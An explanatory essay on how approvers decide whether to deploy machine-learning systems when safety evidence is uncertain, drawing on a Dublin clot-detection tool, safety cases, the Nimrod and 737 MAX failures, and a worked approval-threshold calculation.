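# Deciding whether to deploy a machine-learning system when its safety evidence is uncertain

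## Why machine learning leaves doubt about safety

Developers train a machine-learning model on many thousands of images, scans or texts, using a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit those examples well enough. Car makers use such models to spot pedestrians, and hospitals use them to read scans. Before such a system goes into use, an approver (the person or body accountable for the decision) must decide whether to allow it. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power have long made such decisions about ordinary software, using methods that start from a written account of what the software must do. For a trained model, that account is always partly missing, which causes much of the approver's difficulty.

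### A hospital's decision

In February 2023 the Mater Misericordiae University Hospital in Dublin introduced a commercial AI tool in its radiology department. The tool checks CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung, including scans that doctors ordered for other reasons. When it detects a possible clot, it alerts a trainee radiologist, who checks the scan. An approver weighing such a tool can find encouraging figures in earlier studies of similar algorithms. *Unexpected early pulmonary thrombi in war injured patients* cites a sensitivity (the share of real clots flagged) of 91.6% and a specificity (the share of clot-free scans left alone) of 99.7% from those studies.

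The hospital's own experience was different. *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* (O'Herlihy, Gorman and colleagues, 2026) compared four months before the tool arrived with the same four months a year later. On the scans it analysed, the tool flagged 21 of 32 incidental clots, a sensitivity of 65.6%. It did not analyse 21.3% of the eligible scans, including those of three patients with clots, largely because of a local fault in selecting and routing scans. Even so, the share of scans with a reported incidental clot rose from 0.35% to 0.63%. The researchers could not separate the effect of the alerts from that of radiologists looking harder. No clinical trial has settled whether the extra clots, most of them in smaller arteries, need treatment.

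The 65.6% sensitivity is uncertain because it is based on only 32 clots, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 80%. It was also measured against the radiologists' own reports, which the alerts had helped to shape, so the figures leave out any clot that both the tool and the radiologist missed. Approving the tool may well have been the right decision, but nobody could have inferred the lower sensitivity, or the missing fifth of the scans, from the earlier test results.

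Dublin is not unusual in this respect. Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) ran one chest X-ray tool, with the same settings, at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria (*Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*). Its sensitivity for lung nodules ranged from 58% to 83%. The share of nodule alerts that were correct ranged from 13% to 69%, partly because nodules were far more common at some hospitals than at others. Some sites had very few cases, and the researchers could not identify the causes. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) reviews six studies that tested a model both where its developers had built it and elsewhere. Overall accuracy usually fell only a little. In the worst case, a neck-fracture detector kept its sensitivity on a group of older trauma patients, but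 its specificity dropped from 94% to 70%. That study was small, and its method of selecting cases could have introduced bias. These studies show an approver that a drop is likely but give little help in predicting its size at a particular hospital.

### What a safety case contains

The usual way to justify such a decision is with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. (Many engineers say "assurance case" or "assurance argument".) It consists of claims, which are statements that are either true or false, evidence for them, and the reasoning that connects the two. *Artificial intelligence in health care* points out that writing a safety case is also useful in itself because it exposes unspoken assumptions, which other people can then question.

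Suppose a hospital receives a very small safety case for a clot-finding tool. Its top claim, supported by three sub-claims, is that the tool is acceptably safe as a second check on contrast CT scans at this hospital.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What the evidence takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| The tool analyses at least 99% of eligible scans | One month's scan log, matched against the tool's outputs | The month included every type of scan the hospital performs |
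| The tool flags at least 85% of visible clots | A test on 300 past scans with known clots | The labels are correct and future scans will resemble past ones |
| A radiologist still reads every scan in full | A written procedure and an audit of 200 reports | Silence from the tool does not make the reading less careful |

The Dublin figures would have refuted the first sub-claim and cast serious doubt on the second. Even if all three sub-claims were true, false alarms could still lead doctors to give blood thinners to people who had no clot, a weakness that no row of the table shows. The argument can therefore fail at the step from the sub-claims to the top claim, even when every piece of evidence is sound.

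Real safety cases are much larger. *Ergo, SMIRK is safe*, a published safety case for the machine-learning part of an emergency braking system, uses 34 separate documents and other items to support a single pedestrian detector. In England, the maker of a health IT system writes a safety case under a standard called DCB0129, and the organisation that deploys the system assesses the risks in its own setting under DCB0160. The deploying hospital may ask for the maker's safety case, as the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains, but it cannot delegate its own assessment.

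NHS England is now reviewing these standards, and concedes in its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* that they do not adequately address the risks of AI. In the opinion piece *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap*, the pharmacist Khozam (2025) blames the standards' assumptions that a system behaves consistently, that testing reveals all the risks, and that use will match the tests. At least the last of these assumptions did not hold for the Dublin tool.

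### Three kinds of uncertainty

Some of an approver's uncertainty comes from randomness in the world. Nobody can say whether the next patient will have a clot, or whether it will be somewhere hard to see. Testing can measure how often such things happen but cannot prevent them.

Other doubt comes from not knowing enough about the system, and further study can reduce it. The Dublin tool found 7 of 9 clots on scans taken soon after contrast dye was injected (the late arterial phase) but only 9 of 16 on scans taken later (the venous phase). The difference may reflect a real weakness in the model or chance in a small sample, and a few hundred more cases would probably show which.

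Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, define assurance uncertainty as a lack of knowledge, and therefore of confidence, about whether the argument in a safety case is complete and valid. This includes whether the evidence is good enough, the reasoning is sound, the top-level claim is the right one, and the argument will remain valid over time.

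Burton and Herd grade this doubt on a scale borrowed from the economist Sheila Dow. The Dublin result of 21 out of 32 illustrates the levels. The first is chance variation, which has a measurable spread. The second is the statistical confidence in an estimate, here the interval from 48% to 80%. The third is whether the evidence is complete enough to be relevant, which here depends on whether the radiologists' reports caught the clots that were there. The fourth is whether anyone understands the situation well enough to know which features of a scan matter. Numbers describe the first two levels well, but by the fourth only judgement is left. Doubt at the upper levels therefore remains even when the confidence interval is narrow.

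### Where machine learning strains the usual principles

In *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, Hawkins, Habli and Kelly identify "4+1" principles common to software safety standards in different industries. Four are about the software, and the fifth is about how firmly to establish the other four. They wrote with conventional software in mind, and machine learning makes all five harder to satisfy.

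Principle 1 requires developers to define safety requirements for each way in which the software could contribute to a hazard. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of infusion pumps that registered one keystroke as several, so that a nurse who entered 10 mL an hour could set the pump to 100. Once someone has noticed this danger, developers can write the requirement that prevents it in one sentence. A pedestrian detector is harder to specify. Developers train a model on examples because they cannot write rules for recognizing a pedestrian in pixels, and people may not even agree on what counts as a pedestrian. Burton calls this the specification paradox in a set of seminar slides, *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning* (2023). Without a full specification, it is hard to define the conditions under which the function is safe, and test data drawn from the same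 source as the training data may share its omissions.

Under Principle 2, engineers must preserve the intent of a requirement as they break it down into detail. In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus landed at Warsaw on a very wet runway, banked to one side. The requirement not to deploy certain brakes in the air was sensible, but engineers had defined "on the ground" as a weight of 12 tons on each main landing gear or, for some of the brakes, wheels turning faster than 72 knots. Neither condition held in time, the aircraft ran off the runway, and two people died. Investigators could at least find the step at which the intent was lost. For a trained model, engineers have to translate a risk target, such as an acceptable rate of accidents, into a metric, such as the share of pedestrians detected in test images. Burton offers a sample requirement that the model must detect each pedestrian within critical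 range in any sequence of N images, with a true positive rate and a position error "sufficient to avoid collisions". He leaves N, the rate and the error open, and he lists target values for common metrics among the unsolved research questions.

Under Principle 3, the software must satisfy its requirements. For conventional software, engineers combine tests, expert review and mathematical proof, and Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that even this combination leaves gaps. For a trained model, the evidence is mostly statistical: engineers run the model on a sample and count the failures. The count carries over to real use only if the samples are independent and come from the same distribution as the inputs the model will meet, and Burton and Herd observe that practice often falls short of both conditions. Proof techniques for neural networks can show, for instance, that no small change to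 one particular image will alter the output, but as of 2023 they did not scale to the whole range of images a car might encounter. Rare harms make the problem worse, as attempts to prove driverless cars safe through test driving have shown.

Under the fourth principle, developers must identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour that the requirements did not foresee. In 2005 a Boeing 777 out of Perth gave its crew false warnings and dangerous autopilot commands. One of its accelerometers had failed four years earlier, and the software had switched to a backup. A restart wiped the record of the fault, so when the backup also failed, the software went back to the broken sensor. Engineers can correct a design error like this once they have found it, but developers expect a trained model to keep some errors after training. Retraining to fix one failure can cause another, so Burton and Herd want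 evidence that an update has not made some other property unacceptably worse. A common safeguard is a second mechanism that detects inputs unlike the training data. Its effectiveness is hard to show, because such inputs are rare and because nobody can say exactly what is unfamiliar without a full definition of what is familiar.

The "+1" principle ties the required confidence to the software's contribution to risk. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, a hard-wired protection system backs up the computerised one. The two fail independently enough that the computerised system needs less evidence than it would alone. The Boeing 777's main flight computer has no such backup, and its makers produced mathematical proofs along with extensive testing. Relying on such evidence alone is mostly not an option for a trained model, since Burton and Herd found no industry consensus on which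 methods would suffice. A trained model can still have a backup, and the radiologist in Dublin is roughly that. A backup helps only as far as it is independent, though, and the Dublin researchers suspected that the tool had changed how carefully people read the scans, although any such change was probably for the better.

Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, take the integrity of conventional safety-critical systems as the standard to match. They say only that the extensions to current practice they identify "may go some way" to reducing the gaps.

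### How complexity turns into doubt about the argument

Burton and Herd trace assurance uncertainty to complexity in the environment, in the observations and in the model. A city street contains more situations than anyone can list. Cameras capture it with limited resolution and field of view, and with some noise. The model then interprets these images, and it may respond differently to two that look the same to a person. Each of these makes it harder to predict how the system will behave, and so harder to judge whether an argument about its behaviour is right.

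They express this formally. Let M be the model and i an input, such as one camera image. A(i) stands for the assumptions about the operating domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is approved to work, and G(i, M(i)) for the guarantee that the output is safe. Ideally G would hold for every input that meets A. No realistic model manages that, so the condition for "acceptably safe" is a probability:

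Pr[ G(i, M(i)) holds, given that A(i) holds ] ≥ AC

AC is the acceptance criterion, here a minimum success rate set beforehand. The probability weights each input by how often it occurs in the operating domain, but nobody knows those weights for a city street. Testers therefore take a finite sample, count the failures, and treat every sample as equally likely. They often cannot observe G directly, so they measure properties they hope will stand in for it, such as precision or robustness to noise.

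The tool's overall sensitivity depends heavily on the mix of scans. If the Dublin figures are accurate, its sensitivity is 78% on late arterial scans and 56% on venous ones. It would then find about 58% of clots in a hospital where nine in ten appear on venous scans, and about 76% in one where nine in ten appear on late arterial scans. Testing the same model in one hospital would therefore give the wrong sensitivity for the other.

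Assurance uncertainty here means not knowing how far the estimated failure rate is from the real one. Larger samples reduce it only in part. The rest depends on arguments that the sample was representative and that the right properties were measured, which are matters of judgement. Burton and Herd suggest narrowing the problem where the argument does not hold. For example, a car that must avoid every obstacle does not need a definition of a pedestrian, and tighter limits on the operating domain leave fewer situations for the argument to cover.

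The doubt therefore varies greatly from one application to another. Burton rates it low for simple regression models that estimate a sensor reading and high for deep neural networks that predict what pedestrians will do. Burton and Herd also cite an earlier project that produced a convincing safety case for a simple function built with a simple learning technique. An approver who refused all machine learning would reject that function despite its safety case.

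### Justified confidence, felt confidence and the model's score

The standards body ISO defines assurance as having good grounds for "justified confidence" in a claim, a definition Burton and Herd adopt. Justified confidence is the degree of belief that the evidence supports, and two people who reason soundly from the same evidence should reach similar levels of it. It differs from felt confidence, which is how sure the approver actually is. A well-made presentation or a good record with another product can raise felt confidence without any change in the evidence.

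Many models also produce their own confidence score, which is easy to mistake for one of the other two. A typical classifier ends with a function called softmax, which turns its raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to one. Someone must check these scores against outcomes before a score of 0.97 for "clot" can be taken to mean that 97 out of 100 such scans show a clot, because neural networks are often overconfident on inputs unlike their training data. Basar and colleagues could not test their X-ray tool's scores because they had only its yes-or-no outputs. Even a well-checked score applies to a single scan, so the approver cannot use it to determine whether every scan reaches the tool or whether the safety case left out a hazard.

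People can also feel confident in a claim because of a true figure that has little to do with it. The Dublin tool was 99.6% accurate on the scans it analysed. That is a weak reason to approve it, because clots were so rare on those scans that a tool that never flagged anything would have been 99.3% accurate.

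## How doubt affects willingness to approve

An approver who is unsure whether a system is safe enough may refuse one that is or approve one that is not. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the British defence ministry's science laboratory, describes these errors in terms of timing. People may use a system too soon, while it is still unsafe, or too late, and miss out on benefits it could have provided.

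Demanding stronger evidence lowers the chance of approving a poor system but raises the chance of refusing a good one. Suppose a hospital tests clot-finding tools on 32 scans with known clots. A tool that finds 75% of clots in the long run would be good enough, and one that finds 50% would not. If the hospital approves any tool that finds at least 21 of the 32, it has about a 6% chance of approving the poor tool and an 8% chance of refusing the good one. If it raises the pass mark to 24, the chance of approving the poor tool falls below 1%, but the chance of refusing the good one rises to 41%. To reduce both errors, the hospital needs a larger or better test.

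The harm from wrongly approving a tool is also easier to see than the harm from wrongly refusing it. If a false alarm leads a doctor to prescribe blood thinners and the patient bleeds, an investigator can trace the harm back to the tool and to the person who approved it. When a hospital refuses the tool, a patient whose clot goes unnoticed will probably never learn that the tool might have found it. An approver who fears blame therefore has a reason to refuse that is unrelated to the evidence.

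### Aversion to unknown probabilities

People tend to prefer a known risk to an unknown one, even when they have no reason to think the unknown one is worse. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described the standard example in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. A second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on. Many people would rather draw from the first urn, whichever colour they bet on.

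No single estimate of the second urn's contents can justify both choices. Let p be the probability that a ball from the second urn is red. Someone who prefers the first urn for a bet on red must think p is less than 1/2. If they also prefer it for a bet on black, they must think 1 − p is less than 1/2, so p is more than 1/2. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion, where "ambiguity" means that the probabilities are unknown.

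An approver might face a similar choice between two tools. One is known from long use to find 70% of clots, and the other is estimated to find between 60% and 90%. An approver who judges each tool by its worst plausible figure will pick the first, although the middle of the second tool's range is 75%. Such an approver will also lean towards refusing a new system if they treat the risks of current practice as known, which they often aren't. Before the Dublin hospital introduced its tool, nobody there knew how many incidental clots the radiologists were missing.

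Most of the evidence comes from students, but Berger and Bosetti, in *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, tested 80 policymakers at the 2015 Paris climate conference, most of them senior officials with real influence over their governments' positions. They were generally ambiguity averse too. To check whether this came from trouble with arithmetic, the researchers included an urn whose contents depended on a coin flip, so anyone who could combine probabilities could work out the odds. Policymakers who were averse to unknown probabilities did not necessarily fail that calculation. Another urn had unknown contents, but two "experts" each gave an assessment, which is close to the position of an approver with conflicting advice. The policymakers are the nearest thing in this research to real approvers, but they were betting on coloured balls, and Berger and Bosetti acknowledge that relatively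 little evidence links such bets to decisions elsewhere.

Theorists also disagree about whether ambiguity aversion is a mistake. Some whom Berger and Bosetti cite argue that a rational person may decline to assign a probability without enough information to support it. Others object that ambiguity aversion leads to irrational behaviour, such as avoiding information. The objection matters for approvers, since a hospital that refuses even a supervised trial because it does not know the odds will not learn them.

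The preference for known probabilities does not always affect what people do. In *The Effect of Ambiguity in Strategic Environments*, Cabrales, Brañas and colleagues had 1,500 people, a representative sample of the Spanish population, play a game in which a group succeeds only if its members contribute enough in total. A model of players who plan for the worst case predicted that they would contribute more when the probabilities were unknown, but on average, not knowing the probabilities made no difference to how much they contributed.

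### Lower tolerance for a machine's mistakes

People may also judge an error more harshly when an algorithm makes it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments in which people could earn money from accurate forecasts. Participants predicted how well MBA students would do in three experiments and ranked US states by their number of airline passengers in the other two. They first saw how a statistical model's forecasts had turned out, how a person's had, both, or neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or the person's.

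The people's forecasts contained 15–29% more error than the model's in the student task and 90–97% more in the airline task. Even so, participants who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, including those who had watched it beat the person. Its fairly small mistakes lowered their confidence in it, while the person's larger mistakes did not consistently lower their confidence in the person.

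If approvers react in the same way, a thorough test report could count against a system because it documents the system's failures, while few hospitals have a comparable record of what their radiologists miss. But there can be good reasons to take a machine's errors more seriously. A flaw in a widely sold model can cause the same kind of clot to be missed in every hospital that uses it, whereas a tired radiologist's mistake affects one scan.

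Later work has found limits to the effect. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same three researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. An approver may therefore be more comfortable with a tool that a doctor can overrule, whether or not the doctor's corrections improve the results. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that in several tasks people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Professionals who made forecasts regularly gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate. None of these studies involved approving a safety-critical system, so they cannot show whether approvers tend to favor or distrust algorithms, or how strongly.

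### How much safer the public wants automated cars to be

Surveys on automated cars measure attitudes to safety directly, but their respondents are members of the public rather than regulators. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people in China whether they would accept different accident rates, either for self-driving cars or for cars with human drivers. By comparing the answers, they estimated that people would tolerate self-driving cars only if they were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than the current one.

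A regulator who adopted the lower of these figures would refuse a car that halved the risk of each mile it drove in place of a person.

People may demand extreme levels of safety partly because they overrate their own driving. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, ran three studies with 4,566 participants and traced these demands to algorithm aversion and to people's belief that they drive better than average. People who believe this would expect a car that is only as safe as the average driver to be less safe than their own driving. Survey respondents also don't have to spend money or wait years for the extra safety they ask for. The safety levels they ask for are still relevant to a regulator who must keep the public's trust after a crash, but they do not establish what risk is acceptable.

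### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod safety case

The evidence about wrongful approval comes mainly from accidents, so it involves real approvers. Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during mid-air refuelling and reached a hot duct in the lower fuselage. The design flaws behind the fire were decades old, and the aircraft's recent safety case should have exposed them.

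*Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* summarizes *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave. It explains that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and writing the safety case became a paperwork exercise. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", yet gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. The fire hazard that later destroyed the aircraft was both open and unclassified.

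Two other parties could have stopped the process. The defence ministry's project team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and later classed the fire hazard as "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off without reading any of them. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss.

The signs of danger were available. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, which uses the Nimrod as a warning, compares the aircraft's safety case with its service records. The safety case put the likelihood of a fuel-coupling leak at once in a million flying hours, but the records showed about 30 such leaks in 1988 alone. The safety case also relied on insulation around the hot ducts, although parts of the ducts had none and elsewhere the insulation had gaps or was in poor condition.

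In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) links failures of this sort to confirmation bias, the habit of seeking evidence for a conclusion already reached while tending to ignore evidence against it. A safety case invites this bias because its top claim is that the system is safe, and its writers then look for support. Haddon-Cave recommended calling it a "risk case" instead, to focus attention on managing risk rather than assuming safety. Dstl advises trying to make the system misbehave, and suspecting that nobody has looked hard enough if the search turns up no negative evidence.

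Safety specialists disagree about how serious a problem confirmation bias is in safety cases. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) reject some other objections to safety cases but accept this one as credible. However, in *The Next Accident Awaits*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2014) asked why the engineers who certify civil aircraft do not suffer badly from the bias if it is so powerful.

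The Nimrod is a single case, which Haddon-Cave examined because it ended in disaster, and he blamed incompetence and concealment as well as the belief that the aircraft was safe. The case is therefore not enough to settle the argument, but it does show that adding approvers gives little protection when each relies on the others to have read the evidence.

### Pressure to finish

Deadlines and budgets make it harder for an approver to act on doubt. While BAE Systems was preparing the Nimrod safety case, which Haddon-Cave described as rushed, the defence ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years. He found that financial targets had displaced safety as a priority there.

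Hawkins points out that when engineers write the safety case after finishing the design, they are under more pressure to show that the system is safe, and their work comes too late to influence it. If they find a serious problem, they can redesign the system at great expense or restrict its use. The Military Aviation Authority warns that they may instead assemble whatever evidence exists into an argument that the problem does not matter, which the safety researcher Tim Kelly called an "apologetic safety case".

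The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX shows that civil aviation has this problem too. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by a committee of the US House of Representatives, describes intense pressure to keep the programme on schedule and compete with Airbus. The regulator had delegated part of its approval work to Boeing employees. In an internal survey from 2016 that the committee obtained, 39% of respondents perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. This partly answers Ladkin's question, since these employees did much the same job as the certifiers he had in mind. Pressure differs from confirmation bias, but it can also lead to wrongful approval.

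### Documents that look like proof

The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a later speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the approvers had signed it off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Few of the engineers at the aircraft's home base knew it existed. He described military safety cases of the time as mostly fat, glossy documents written by consultants, some of them long to help justify the invoice. He thought they had become dangerous because they gave people a false sense of security.

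Diagrams can have the same effect. Many safety cases use Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram of linked boxes containing claims and evidence. Haddon-Cave had seen such diagrams that were yards long and warned of "false comfort in complexity". In one box, for example, engineers may claim that they have acceptably mitigated all identified hazards and cite a log as evidence. The Military Aviation Authority notes that the real argument is seldom that simple, and readers who see the neat box may be less likely to open the log. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes a "paperwork culture" in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe.

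These are observations by experienced investigators and engineers, not experiments, so they can't show how many more approvals a weak argument gets when it is well presented. Haddon-Cave also called safety cases invaluable when people use them as an aid to thinking, and he did not want to abolish them.

A hospital can make a similar mistake by relying on a supplier's test results. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 national survey. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated the models' accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had checked them locally for bias. Because the survey covers hospitals that had put such models to use, it is better evidence about AI approvals than any laboratory study here. It does not show why the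 others had no local evaluation to report, or whether their models were unsafe. But without a local evaluation, a hospital could easily miss a drop in sensitivity like the one in Dublin.

### How practitioners gain confidence

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on safety cases or similar arguments for real systems. They came from industries including cars, aviation, defence, rail and nuclear power, and averaged 16 years of experience in assurance. Sixteen had reviewed such cases and 14 had helped write them. Only five had been approvers, so the interviews mostly show what happens before a case reaches the approver.

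The researchers asked open questions, and two analysts independently labelled the topics in each transcript, then discussed their differences. The table shows how many participants mentioned each main topic.

| Topic | Number of participants, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Methods used to gain confidence | Review 19; defeaters 12; checklists 9; step-by-step questioning of the argument 5; numerical methods on a real system 2 |
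| Uses of the results | Communicating with interested parties 14; understanding risk 8; fixing problems 8; evaluating the argument 7; evaluating the evidence 6; supporting a decision to deploy 6; avoiding confirmation bias 5 |
| Barriers | Extra work 13; poor guidance 12; results hard to interpret 10; subjectivity 9; doubts about whether the assessment itself is trustworthy 9; immature methods 8; safety culture 7; limited adoption of safety cases 6 |

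Every participant relied on colleagues or independent experts to read and criticise the case. One thought the profession trusted these reviews too much. The Nimrod shows why that worry is reasonable, since a review adds nothing if the reviewer does not read the documents.

Twelve participants had used defeaters, which are specific reasons why part of the argument might be wrong. One had produced safety cases for several releases of a product before trying defeaters, and recalled that the team then found about 25 problems it had not seen before, around a dozen of them hard to fix. This single account suggests that ordinary review can miss many problems. Participants also found it hard to know when to stop looking for defeaters, and some worried that leaving resolved ones in the document would invite criticism from readers unfamiliar with the method.

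Thirteen of the 19 practitioners interviewed had a negative view of numerical methods, which combine judgements about each part of a safety argument into one confidence figure. They doubted that people could supply reliable inputs or that a regulator would accept the result. Some thought an unfounded number was worse than none, because managers who trust numbers elsewhere might trust this one too. But 11 of the 13 knew of such methods without ever having applied them to a real system, and another had not heard of them until the interviewer explained them. Of the two people who had used one, one was positive and the other's opinion was unclear. So although the interviews are good evidence that practitioners distrust these methods, they provide very little evidence about whether the methods work.

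Thirteen participants named the extra work as a barrier to assessing confidence, and one described it as asking a manager to delay the project. Seven pointed to problems with safety culture, including a reluctance to look for results that would create more work. Yet 17 said that assessing confidence had helped their past projects, though three also recalled projects it had harmed. Eight thought it should be mandatory, and another eight would recommend it.

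Only six participants described using the results of confidence assessments to support a decision to deploy a system, fewer than half as many as had used them to communicate with interested parties. Diemert and colleagues recruited through their own professional networks, and most participants had never made such a decision themselves. Because the questions were open, some people may also have used results in this way without mentioning it. The figure therefore does not show that two thirds of approvals ignore confidence assessments. But if assessments often do not reach the person deciding, an approver may never see the doubts that reviewers have found, and can feel more confident than the people who examined the evidence.

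## Setting how much doubt the decision can bear

An approver who reads the evidence before setting a standard can adjust the standard to fit the results. A hospital that had hoped for a sensitivity of 85% might see a figure of 66%, as in Dublin, and decide that 60% is enough. Setting the standard first removes that temptation and brings out disagreements about values before anyone knows which side the results support.

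### What to settle before reading the evidence

The table shows what a hospital might write down before it looks at the test results for a clot-finding tool. The figures are invented.

| What to settle | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact use | A second check on contrast CT scans of adults, with a radiologist still reading every scan |
| Alternatives to approval | Carry on as now, pay for a second human reader, or run the tool for four months without showing anyone its alerts |
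| Who gains and who is exposed | Patients whose clots would have gone unnoticed may gain; patients with false alarms may receive blood thinners they do not need |
| Whether harm can be reversed | The hospital can switch the tool off within a day, but it cannot undo a serious bleed |
| Acceptance criteria | The tool analyses at least 99% of eligible scans and, with 95% confidence, flags at least 75% of clots |

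The exact use comes first because the other answers depend on it. The same tool would be far more dangerous if the hospital let it clear scans that no radiologist had read. The alternatives matter because refusing to deploy also has risks. Some systems are much harder to withdraw than others. A hospital can stop using a tool, but a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, cannot recall the copies.

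An acceptance criterion needs a confidence level as well as a target. If the hospital tested the tool on 32 clots and the tool found 24, its measured sensitivity would be 75%, but its true sensitivity could easily be lower. To show with 95% confidence that its true sensitivity is at least 75%, the tool would have to find at least 29 of the 32.

### Principles for acceptable risk

In Britain, employers and operators must generally reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under the Court of Appeal's ruling in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner's death, an employer may leave out a safety measure only if the sacrifice it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The Health and Safety Executive, the British workplace regulator, also generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public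 as intolerable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

In French railway engineering, a new system must be *globalement au moins aussi bon*, meaning at least as good overall as the equivalent already in service. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry proposed a similar test for automated cars, called a positive risk balance. It said authorities should license automated driving only if it is expected to cause less harm than human driving.

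These principles can give different answers. Suppose human drivers cause 100 serious injuries over some amount of driving, and a driverless car would cause 90. An extra sensor would cut that to 70 at a modest price. The car passes both comparisons without the sensor, but ALARP requires the maker to add it. Now suppose the car would cause 102 injuries and nobody knows a practicable way to improve it. It fails both comparisons but could still satisfy ALARP if the risk to each person stayed within the tolerable range.

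Both comparisons also depend on knowing how safe the present system is. They are based on total harm, so a car that halved injuries to passengers but doubled injuries to cyclists could pass. More importantly for an approver in doubt, all of these principles concern how much risk is acceptable, not how sure the approver must be that the system meets the standard.

### The approval threshold

A simple calculation gives a first answer. Suppose a system is either safe or unsafe, where "unsafe" means that it fails the acceptance criteria. Let p be the probability, given the evidence, that it is unsafe. Let B be the benefit of approving it if it is safe, and L the loss from approving it if it is not. Both are relative to refusal, which therefore counts as 0. On average, approval is worth:

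(1 − p) × B − p × L

This is more than 0 when p × (B + L) is less than B, so the approver should approve when:

p < B / (B + L)

If B is 5 and L is 100, the threshold is 5/105, or about 4.8%, so the approver needs justified confidence of just over 95% that the system is safe. The threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to benefit. It is 50% when the two are equal and about 0.1% when the loss is a thousand times the benefit.

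The probability p that a system does not meet the criteria is easy to confuse with its failure probability per demand, which is the chance that it causes a mishap on one use. If p is 4% for a car, there is a 4% chance that the car does not meet the criteria, but even a car that does not meet them may complete nearly all its trips without a crash. The calculation also requires a single value for p, and an approver who is averse to unknown probabilities may set it too high.

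### The value of one more test

An approver who is unsure can often ask for more evidence, and can use the same figures to calculate its value. Suppose p is 8%. Approval is then worth 0.92 × 5 − 0.08 × 100 = −3.4 and refusal is worth 0, so the approver should refuse. Now suppose a further test catches 80% of unsafe systems but wrongly fails 10% of safe ones.

| | Passes the test | Fails the test |
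|---|---|---|
| Safe (92%) | 82.8% | 9.2% |
| Unsafe (8%) | 1.6% | 6.4% |
| Total | 84.4% | 15.6% |
| Chance of being unsafe, given the result | 1.9% | 41% |

If the system passes the test, p falls to 1.9%, which is below the threshold, so the approver should approve. If it fails, p rises to 41%, and the approver should refuse. Testing first and approving only after a pass is worth 0.828 × 5 − 0.016 × 100, or 2.54. Refusing without testing is worth 0, so the test is worth 2.54 before subtracting its cost. Even a perfect test would be worth only 4.6, because the approver would gain 5 in the 92% of cases where the system is safe.

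Delay is one drawback of testing. If the benefit of 5 would build up evenly over five years and the test takes one year, a safe system that passes provides only 4. With the loss unchanged, the test is worth about 1.7.

A test does not help the approver decide if no result would change the decision. With these figures, the approver should approve even after a fail if p starts below about 0.6%, and refuse even after a pass if p starts above about 18%. The approver can check this before anyone pays for the test. A test that cannot change the decision may still help improve the system, but it should not delay approval.

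### Where the calculation breaks down

People often disagree about the values. Someone who puts the loss at 50 instead of 100 gets a threshold of 9.1% and would approve at 8% without further testing. Someone who puts it at 200 gets a threshold of 2.4%. Testing can't show which of them has valued the harm correctly, but more evidence can sometimes lead them to the same decision. In the example, p falls to 1.9% after the pass, which is below all three thresholds, so they would all approve.

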